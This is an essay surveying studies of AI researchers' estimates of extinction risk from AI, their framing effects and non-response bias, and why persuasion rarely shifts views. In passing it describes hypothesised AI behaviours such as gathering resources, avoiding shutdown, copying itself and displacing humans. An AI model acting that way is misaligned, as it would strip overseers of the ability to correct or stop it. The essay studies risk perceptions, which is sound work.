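AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds. In 2023 the team tried to contact everyone who had published at six leading AI research venues in 2022. They found 18,459 working email addresses, offered $50 for taking part, and got 2,778 replies in October, a response rate of 15%.

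Nearly all of these people answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues asked them to assume that such machines will exist one day and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer for the worst outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%.

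Each person also got one of three questions, chosen at random, about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| "Future AI advances", within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

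Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. When Grace and colleagues asked how far concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, 55% said "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". So a researcher can think the public's worries are mostly confused and still see a 5% chance of catastrophe.

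The survey also bears on the dispute between Etzioni and Bostrom about whether a danger that may be decades away deserves work now. Respondents read a summary of Stuart Russell's argument about capable machines with badly chosen objectives. Of these respondents, 54% called the problem he describes very important or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. Support was clearer for safety research as a whole, which 70% wanted society to prioritise more than it did.

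The respondents' answers about AI in 2043 suggest one reason why the typical estimate is no higher than 5%. Grace and colleagues listed eleven traits that might make AI systems risky, and asked how likely it was that at least some leading systems would have each. The median respondent gave ten of the traits at least an even chance. The exception was taking actions to gain power, the trait most important to the standard argument that AI could cause human extinction.

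### 3% name it first

The other number comes from a University College London survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). Between 20 June and 22 July 2024, the researchers emailed 99,516 people selected at random from those who had posted papers in four AI-related categories of a large online archive since 2020. They based their analysis on 4,260 completed surveys. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" rather than asking for probabilities.

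For *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam read and sorted the 3,718 answers by hand. Malicious use was the most common concern, at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%. One respondent who worried about bad actors added that rogue superintelligence was not the problem, and that people would do harm with AI that was far more "stupid".

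With 51 categories, no worry was going to get a large share, and the ranking depends on how finely the team divided them. "Alignment and control" was a separate category (4.0%), and so were superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and the loss of human agency (1.0%). Adding these to existential risk gives up to 12%, though the true total may be a little lower because an answer could go into as many as three categories. That would put fears about advanced AI above malicious use, but merging the kinds of misuse in the same way gives nearly 25%. Karanam acknowledges that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story" for this reason. A fair reading is that about one researcher in ten worried most about advanced AI itself, and many more about what people would do with it.

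O'Donovan and colleagues also found that 87% of the researchers they surveyed thought AI's benefits matched or outweighed its risks, while 9% thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 government survey of the British public, the figures were 57% and 28%.

Researchers' main worries differed with their views about AGI, which the team left undefined. About half of the researchers (51%) agreed that AGI was inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Existential risk or alignment was the top worry for 5% of those who thought it inevitable and 1% of those who did not, while hype was the top worry for 2% and 10% respectively. We would expect this if many of the unworried are capability sceptics. But according to Tech Brew (2025), people who thought AGI inevitable were also more likely to want fast development and to expect more benefits than risks. So expecting AGI seems to make some researchers worried and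 others enthusiastic, which fits the split between the worried and the deployment optimists.

### Why the two numbers don't conflict

The 5% is the median probability that researchers gave for human extinction, and the 3% is the share of researchers who named extinction as their greatest worry, so neither figure can be worked out from the other. Suppose 100 researchers all believe that AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and a 95% chance of filling elections with fake videos. If all 100 named fake videos as their greatest worry, the median probability of extinction would be 5%, but the share naming extinction would be zero. If instead three researchers were certain of extinction and the other 97 thought it impossible, the share would be 3% and the median probability would be zero.

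The two surveys agree quite well where their questions overlap. The researchers who gave a median of 5% for extinction had much the same everyday worries as those in the London survey. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 of their respondents how much concern eleven possible developments deserved over the next thirty years. False information such as deepfakes came first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figure was 79% for manipulation of public opinion, and 73% both for dangerous groups making powerful tools such as engineered viruses and for authoritarian rulers using AI to control people. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh when the scenarios were ranked by extreme concern.

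The London result shows that extinction is not most researchers' main worry, despite headlines that suggest otherwise. O'Donovan and colleagues call the result a "corrective" to the emphasis on long-term risks, but it doesn't show that researchers think existential risk is negligible. Most people's main daily worry about driving isn't death, yet they still wear seat belts. How much effort society should put into preventing a catastrophe depends on its probability and size, which a question about people's main worry doesn't measure.

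### Other experts, other answers

Estimates vary widely between the groups surveyed. A 2019 survey used the AI Impacts question about high-level machine intelligence and invited 2,652 authors from the same two conferences that AI Impacts had used in 2016. The 524 who replied gave a median probability of 2% for extremely bad outcomes. In 2022, 36% of 327 language-technology researchers agreed it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, AI experts gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.38%. Grace and colleagues list these results beside their own and say that the surveys differ substantially from one another.

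Estimates are much higher in groups that people join because they are worried. In February 2026, organisers of a summit on existential security polled its participants, who were leading figures in existential risk and AI safety. The 59 who let the organisers share their answers gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and a mean of 34%. These people have probably thought about the question more than almost anyone, but they also chose careers on the basis of their answer to it, so their median is a poor guide to the views of AI researchers in general. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a similar pattern at a public event on AI risk at Harvard, where the audience's median answer to a version of the AI Impacts question was between 40% and 60% before anyone had spoken. The paper attributes much of the gap to the kind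 of people who come to such events.

Severin Field interviewed 25 AI researchers about recursive self-improvement. In *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (2026) writes that researchers at the leading companies worry most about automating "their own" job. Twenty-five interviews cannot show how common a view is, and people who agreed to talk about recursive self-improvement are likely to think it matters. But the interviews do show which part of the problem worries insiders, and the London survey had no category for it.

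The AI Impacts survey shows more clearly how common this view was in 2023. Grace and colleagues asked respondents about the argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent thought there was an "even chance" that the argument was broadly correct. The median respondent also gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years after high-level machine intelligence, and a 60% chance within thirty. The typical researcher therefore did not expect an intelligence explosion but considered one a real possibility.

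Luye Bao and two colleagues took a different approach in a survey of 2,352 AI scientists, published in 2025. They asked about both risks and benefits, and grouped respondents statistically by their patterns of answers. O'Donovan and colleagues, who think this survey is more robust than most, summarise how the scientists compare with the public.

| Group | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
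| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The scientists were far more positive about AI than the public, but the largest group of them saw large dangers as well as large benefits. This fits the AI Impacts finding that 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. A survey that asks only whether someone is "for" or "against" AI would miss it. (The Pew Research Center's comparison of experts and the public also found the experts more optimistic, though both groups wanted more regulation.)

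The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel separated the two halves of the problem better than any of these surveys. In its ninth survey, in mid-2026, the panel's experts estimated how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of people by 2100, under different speeds of AI progress. The median estimate was 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The panel's definition of catastrophe differs slightly from the other surveys' because it includes disasters from which humanity recovers but excludes a loss of control over AI that kills no one.

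The table sets the main surveys side by side.

| Survey and date | Who answered | Response rate | What they were asked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 authors from two conferences | 21% | Chance that the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | Median 5% |
| AI Impacts, June–August 2022 | 738 authors from two conferences | 17% | Same question | Median 5%, mean 14% |
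| AI Impacts, October 2023 | 2,778 authors from six venues | 15% | Same question | Median 5%, mean 9% |
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | 1,321 of the same authors | 15% | Chance that AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| University College London, June–July 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers | 4–8%, depending on the count | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3% existential risk |
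| University College London, June–July 2024 | Same | Same | Balance of risks and benefits | 87% said benefits match or outweigh risks |
| Bao and colleagues, published 2025 | 2,352 AI scientists | 8% | Views of AI's risks and benefits | 41% saw high risks and high benefits |
| Field, published 2026 | 25 AI researchers | Interviews | Views of recursive self-improvement | Strong worry about automated AI research |
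| Safety leaders, February 2026 | 59 summit participants | Volunteers | Chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25% |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, mid-2026 | AI experts on a standing panel | Standing panel | Chance of an AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

None of these groups is expert in everything the question involves. AI researchers know how the systems work, but the danger also depends on how governments respond. When the Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 foreign-policy experts about AI in 2035, only 5% expected domestic regulators and courts to keep up with the technology.

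### Do the questions produce the worry?

AI Impacts invited Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president, to take part in its 2023 survey, but he declined after reading the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his objection that merely asking for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. He also disliked being told to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, since not every researcher thinks it will. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it. He complained that the survey invited speculation about extinction without saying how AI would cause it.

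Dietterich is right that the question assumes human-level machines will exist, so someone who thinks they never will could still answer 5%. In the formula for risk, the answers mostly measure the second factor. But the three extinction questions don't make that assumption, and their medians were 5%, 10% and 5%.

Van Erven's complaint is harder to answer. A respondent who wrote 5% may have been thinking of a rogue superintelligence, an engineered plague or humans slowly becoming irrelevant. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, concedes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that it isn't clear which outcomes people had in mind, and that the share who meant literal extinction may be low. Newspapers that report "a 5% risk of extinction" therefore leave out half of the question.

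O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the survey on other grounds. They say that it treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, that a single probability hides how uncertain and divided they are, and that the format leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. The first is a good criticism of how people use the results. The last seems unfair, because the same survey asked about eleven dangers, most of them unrelated to extinction, and let respondents add their own. O'Donovan and colleagues also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk, but the London team has views too. Karanam, for instance, writes of "media hype surrounding existential risk" in presenting the team's results.

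Grace's main reply on framing is that her team tests for its effects by asking about the worst outcomes in four different ways, and the medians barely change. She adds that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction.

The means, however, show some variation that the medians don't. When respondents had to divide 100% between five outcomes, they gave the worst a mean of 9%, but a question about extinction or disempowerment alone produced a mean of 16.2%. The two questions are not identical, but the second doesn't obviously describe a more likely outcome, so part of the gap is probably a framing effect. People seem to give a disaster a higher probability when they are asked about it on its own.

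The median answer was 5% for extinction from AI by any route but 10% for extinction through loss of control, which is only one of those routes and so cannot be more likely. The two sets of answers differ less than their medians do. People mostly answer such questions in round numbers, and 47% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10% on the general question, compared with 51% on the narrower one. Because those shares fall on either side of half, the median jumps from 5% to 10%. For the same reason, a median that stays at exactly 5% year after year is weaker evidence of stable opinion than it seems.

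Questions about dates were much more sensitive to wording. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, and their combined answer was 17 years. The other half estimated its probability after fixed numbers of years, and their answers implied 34 years. The gap was even larger between a question about tasks and one about occupations. The combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines could do every task better than people by 2047, but for every occupation the date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the dates should be close. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the 69-year gap.

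The Forecasting Research Institute found the most extreme framing effect among college graduates. When the researchers first gave examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X", estimates of existential risk from AI fell by nearly six orders of magnitude, roughly the difference between 5% and 1 in 20 million. If AI researchers react the same way, their 5% estimate may mean little more than that they think the outcome is unlikely but can't rule it out.

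AI Impacts offers several replies. Someone who believes the chance is one in a million but wants to enter a whole number would naturally write 0 or 1 rather than 5. Many respondents also gave 10%, 20% or 50%, and it would be strange if they all meant a minuscule chance. These are good points. Grace also argues that people who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher estimates than people who haven't. If the high numbers were a mistake, she suggests, more thought should have lowered them. This argument is weaker, because people who find the danger plausible are more likely to spend time thinking about it.

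The framing effects mostly show that few researchers have a settled probability of extinction in mind, and that they make one up when asked. Grace more or less accepts this, and says that readers should treat the results as rough estimates. She defends the survey on the grounds that it disproves the old claim that nobody in AI was worried. Disproving that doesn't require an accurate probability. The forecasts about particular abilities are a reason to avoid relying on the survey for more than that. In 2023 the same researchers expected AI to write a bestselling novel twenty years before it could produce publishable mathematical theorems, but by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics.

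### The people who did not reply

In 2023, 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted did not answer its survey. If they were much less worried than the 15% who did, non-response bias would make the field look more worried than it is.

AI Impacts tried to prevent this. Its invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The $50 payment was meant to attract people with no particular interest in the topic, and a trial had shown that it raised the response rate. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit when extinction came up. About 15% of the people who opened the survey answered nothing, but they could see only the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction.

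A keen minority of worried researchers is very unlikely to have produced Grace's result. Only 10.3% of respondents said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. The best evidence comes from respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents.

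It doesn't deal with sceptics who, like Dietterich, declined to take part. Grace knows of a few such cases. In 2024 her team gave people who declined the survey a link where they could explain why, and two of the 12 who used it said they wanted to prevent what they thought such research would lead to. She thinks this motive might account for at most about 10% of refusals, but 12 people are too few to support any figure.

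In 2023, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5%. If 48% of non-respondents held that view, the median for the whole group would be below 5%. A gap of ten percentage points between respondents and non-respondents is entirely possible, so the exact median deserves little weight. But for only one in ten researchers overall to see a chance of 5% or more, the figure among non-respondents would have to be about 1.5%, which is very hard to believe. The survey is therefore good evidence that a large share of AI researchers take the possibility seriously, though it does not reliably show whether that share is 40% or 60%.

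Women were about two-thirds as likely to respond as the average, and they tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, so correcting for their low response rate would slightly lower the estimated risk. People who took their first degree in Asia were also less likely to respond, but they thought the risk was higher, so correcting for this would raise the estimate.

The London survey is more exposed to the same problem. It offered no payment, and its response rate was 7.6% counting everyone who started, or 4% counting only the 4,260 responses in the analysis. Grace uses the 4% figure when she compares the two surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer. They also surveyed only in English, and they included social scientists who study AI and scientists from other fields who use it. That is a reasonable definition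 of an AI researcher, but it is broader than people who publish at the field's top conferences, which could explain some of the difference in tone between the two surveys' results.

Nobody has a good way to find out what researchers who don't answer the surveys think. AI Impacts suggests paying a random group much more than $50 to see whether the answers change as more people reply. Until someone does this, a large sample is little reason to trust a survey, because four thousand self-selected people can be as unrepresentative as four hundred.

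### Is the field becoming more worried?

In the AI Impacts surveys, the median probability researchers gave to extremely bad outcomes stayed at 5% between 2016 and 2023. But the median probability of extremely good outcomes fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and 2023, and the share of researchers who wanted society to give safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023.

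Researchers came to expect powerful AI much sooner without becoming more afraid of it. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, found that the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence had hardly moved in six years, from 2061 to 2059 (the later paper gives 2060). Over the next 14 months, which included the release of ChatGPT, the forecast moved up to 2047. Yet over the same period the mean probability researchers gave to extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who put it at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. These changes aren't necessarily inconsistent, because researchers were asked to assume that the machines will exist and judge only how things will turn out. But they do suggest that faster progress alone doesn't make researchers more worried about the result.

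These numbers are now old. AI Impacts promised the results of its 2024 round "soon", but in November 2026 researchers were still using the 2023 answers as a benchmark. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), for example, compares them with the answers that 241 language models gave to the same question. The models' answers can't replace a new survey of people, because the models learned from text in which people had already argued about the number. The London survey also took place before the reasoning models, mathematical results and security incidents of the next two years.

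A newer survey suggests greater alarm. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on 7 November that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. This may not be directly comparable with the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. In that survey, 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current one and 39% a faster one. In the London survey a year later, Tech Brew reports, about four in ten opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% were in favour.

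These figures don't establish a rise from 35% to more than half. The 2023 question asked what would make people optimistic, not what they would support, and it did not offer the option of stopping. Someone can also oppose developing AI "as quickly as possible" without wanting it to go any slower than it does now. Wording can easily change which side has the majority, since 70% of respondents in the AAAI's survey opposed halting research until safety mechanisms were in place. The respondents may also differ as much as the questions do. A majority for slowing down would be expected among safety researchers in any year, but it would be news among authors at the top conferences. We can't treat the November figure as the latest point on a trend that began with AI Impacts unless we know who was sampled and how they were recruited.

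The most direct test would be to ask researchers now publishing at the same six venues the 2023 questions, word for word. If the panel's experts are typical, and they think rapid progress raises the risk fivefold, the estimates should have risen. If they haven't, many researchers who once doubted that powerful AI was near have probably become deployment optimists.

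## Why does argument so rarely change researchers' minds?

Informed people's estimates of AI risk can differ a hundredfold. One possible reason is that the unworried don't know the arguments, in which case hearing them explained well should change their minds. Another is that the two sides start from different assumptions about how the world works, so they could understand each other perfectly and still disagree. A few studies help distinguish these explanations because they measured what people knew or gave them time to learn the arguments.

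### Do the unworried know the arguments?

Many AI researchers know little about the research that the worried rely on. For a 2025 survey, Field asked 111 AI researchers and engineers how well they knew certain terms from it, including "instrumental convergence". This is the name for the idea that almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Only 21% knew the idea well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. (The paper's abstract says that only 21% had "heard of" it, which is a slip.)

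Field also asked how much people agreed with nine statements, and found two clusters of beliefs. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that the risks are overstated. People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent tend to expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. The two groups are not sharply separated. Although 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% thought such risks were generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

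The people who knew least about safety research were the least worried. Among those less familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than people), 41% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 15% of those who knew it well or fairly well. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

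The correlation doesn't show this, because worry can also lead people to study the danger. About 9% of Field's respondents were AI safety researchers, and even a group that small can produce the pattern. Consider an invented sample of 100 people:

- Ten are safety researchers. They all know about instrumental convergence, and none of them thinks the risks are overstated.
- Ninety are other researchers. Ten know the idea and 80 don't, and half of each group think the risks are overstated.

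Of the 20 people who know the idea, five (25%) think the risks are overstated, compared with 40 of the 80 who don't know it (50%). The correlation is −0.20, close to Field's −0.23, even though knowing the idea makes no difference among the ordinary researchers. Recalculating Field's figure without the safety researchers would be a simple way to check whether they explain the correlation. Even if they don't, a correlation of −0.23 means that familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers.

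People can also hold an idea without knowing its name. Field found that 51% of respondents expected sufficiently advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is much of what instrumental convergence predicts. At least some of them must have been among the 63% who barely knew the term.

Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied. In the much larger AI Impacts survey, researchers who had thought little about the subject were no less worried than the other respondents.

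### What happens when people hear the case

Field's survey included a small experiment, which can separate cause from correlation. Each respondent read one of four short passages, chosen at random, and then rated the nine statements again. Three were warnings: Stuart Russell's reply to Jaron Lanier, an essay on dangerous technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, included for comparison, was a magazine article about AI misuse that didn't mention AGI or extinction.

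Respondents became slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the different passages had similar effects. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment is good evidence against a large effect but could easily have missed a modest one. Respondents also read for only a few minutes, which is far less time than it takes to learn a subject.

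Some respondents' objections suggest that more reading would not have helped. These people understood what they had read, but didn't think that kind of argument should persuade anyone. One complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another said that anyone with a scientific brain knows not to extrapolate from a graph.

Conversation may work better. In February and March 2022 the researcher Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all chosen from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. Gates spent 40 to 60 minutes with each, presenting the standard arguments about advanced AI and asking what they thought. Five or six months later, 51% reported that the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. ChatGPT had not yet come out, so its release can't explain the result. But the study had no comparison group, and a "lasting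 effect" may be anything from a new worry to a slightly better understanding of why one isn't worried. Gates also found that machine-learning researchers preferred technical material by others in their field to philosophical material.

What people have already heard seems to affect whether an argument changes their minds. At the Harvard event in March 2026, Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes and then answered objections for much longer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event.

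| Knew the arguments beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| At expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% |

Soares is one of the paper's two authors, there was no control group, and some of the audience may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. The 20% in the bottom row is two people. Still, we would expect this pattern if arguments mostly persuade people who haven't heard them before. Someone who has already considered an argument learns nothing new by hearing it again, so it can be reasonable for them not to change their mind. But before the talk, the newcomers were no calmer than the rest of this unusually worried audience, and familiarity had no clear relation to people's estimates.

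### Four months of paid persuasion

The Forecasting Research Institute tested persuasion on a larger scale in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes 169 participants, made up of superforecasters and experts on particular risks. The institute rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that made others' forecasts more accurate.

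Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither the experts nor the superforecasters changed the other group's views much. At the end, the median expert's estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was still about eight times the median superforecaster's.

This is surprising if the two groups respected each other. A weather forecaster who learns that an equally good colleague expects rain should raise her own estimate of the chance of rain, even before she hears the reason. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later found that the two groups did about equally well overall on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, though the participants could not have known this at the time.

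In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander suggested that unfamiliarity with the arguments about AI and extinction was still to blame. He thought many participants had hardly encountered them before, and that a couple of months of discussion among a dozen other questions was not enough to absorb them. Another critic, who had taken part, hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning.

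### Eighty hours with the other side

The institute's next study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), partly tested these objections. It brought together 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists, many of whom were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

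The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays making the case for concern and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which the two had to summarise each other's views.

| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end |
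|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried | 25% | 20% |

Even this small movement was partly due to the news. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Among the sceptics, about as many lowered their estimates as raised them.

Rosenberg and colleagues defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so an AI takeover that left most people alive would not count. This definition explains little of the gap between sceptics and worried participants. When asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the median sceptic said 1% and the median worried participant said 32%.

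The groups also understood each other's arguments. At the end, both wrote down the best arguments on each side, and their lists largely matched. Both knew that the sceptics thought it would be very hard to kill everyone and saw little real-world evidence for the theory, and that the worried group thought alignment was an unsolved problem and competition would make companies careless. Some participants still complained that the other side didn't understand them, and people can list an argument without fully feeling its force. But the groups still disagreed after 80 hours of study, so a lack of understanding is unlikely to explain why well-read sceptics remain unworried.

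The study is weaker evidence about researchers who have never looked into the subject. Only two of the 11 sceptics were experts of any kind, and all 11 had stayed sceptical through four months of debate in the tournament. People who are easily persuaded by the arguments were therefore unlikely to be in the group. Unfamiliarity may still explain some of the calm among AI researchers in general, though not among these sceptics.

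### Which facts would bring the two sides together?

If the groups disagreed about what AI would be able to do in a few years, they could find out who was right by waiting. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore asked participants to look for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. They chose a few dozen of about 250 ideas for forecasts. The table gives the median answers to five of them.

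| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: how likely? | Sceptics' risk if it happens / doesn't | Worried: how likely? | Worried group's risk if it happens / doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off | 1% | 1% / 0.1% | 25% | 25% / 23% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1% / 0.02% | 30% | 28% / 17% |
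| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 20% | 6% / 32% |
| AI solves new mathematical problems | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% | 10% | 20% / 24% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 25% | 25% / 25% |

The question about evaluators narrowed disagreement the most. One sceptic and one worried participant, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake and Yael, began at 0.2% and 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points.

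- If evaluators find the dangerous abilities, Blake goes to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%. The gap *widens* to about 30 points.
- If they don't, Blake stays at about 0.2% and Yael falls to 19.4%. The gap narrows to about 19 points.

Rosenberg and colleagues combined the pair's forecasts into a 22% chance that evaluators would find the abilities. That makes the expected gap after the evaluation a little under 22 points. Answering one of the best questions anyone could find would therefore close only about 5% of the disagreement, mostly because the worried side would become a little less worried if evaluators didn't find the abilities.

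Progress that makes headlines would change their minds even less. Both groups thought AI was unlikely to solve new mathematical problems by 2030, which it has since done, but neither expected this to change its estimate much. A capability sceptic who had ruled out such progress would have more reason to reconsider.

Of the questions about events before 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If leading alignment researchers halved their risk estimates, the median worried participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, while most sceptics wouldn't change theirs. Presumably participants would treat such a change as a sign of new evidence rather than simply follow the crowd. But they trusted only their own side to recognise good evidence, which helps to explain why learning the other side's estimate had so little effect.

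The researchers got the 5% figure by asking about one event at a time, so they don't know what several surprises together would do. The sceptics' low starting estimates are also a mathematical reason to expect small changes. A person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Someone at 0.1% can therefore give themselves at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%, because a 10% chance of holding that estimate already adds 0.1% to the average.

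People may also not know what would change their minds. The worried participants mostly expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet some lowered their estimates during the study because of the political response to AI. They also estimated the risk if, before 2030, AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate disasters. Their median estimate was 37% after about ten minutes' thought and 17% after about an hour's, which was lower than their median estimate if the disasters didn't happen.

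### A disagreement about speed

The groups' long-run forecasts were much closer. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a broad set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, or a collapse in average well-being.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Worried |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Bad outcome before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
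| Bad outcome between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Bad outcome between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Bad outcome at any time in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

(The figures for the separate periods don't add up to the total because each is a median.)

80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights the finding that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years. This agreement shouldn't carry much weight, since nobody has shown skill at forecasting centuries ahead. But it shows that these sceptics didn't think machines would always be harmless or stupid. They disagreed with more worried forecasters almost entirely about how long the danger would take to develop.

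The skeptics expected AI to outthink people in most fields this century, but to take about another 350 years to displace them. Their reasons included the difficulty of physical work, the many less common tasks that still need humans, and the possibility that society would choose not to deploy the most powerful systems. The worried group expected AI that matched people to speed up its own improvement, and thought it could act in the world through computers and people. These are disagreements about facts, but few of the relevant facts will be known by 2030.

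Several sceptics also objected to the idea that they were unconcerned. One said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance. People who give very different probabilities can therefore disagree much less about what to do.

### Where the burden of proof lies

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that humans would die out within decades after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years. The worried group noted that the arrival of humans had wiped out large mammals on most continents, so they found it extraordinary to claim that humanity would keep its place alongside something more intelligent.

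One worried participant described the difference as a choice of default. The sceptics assume that humanity survives unless a series of things goes wrong, while the worried assume that it doesn't unless a series of things goes right. Suppose there are four steps in each case. If each step towards disaster has a 30% chance, given the ones before it, then

*chance of catastrophe = 0.3⁴ = about 0.8%*

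If each step towards safety has an 80% chance, given the ones before it, then

*chance of catastrophe = 1 − 0.8⁴ = about 59%*

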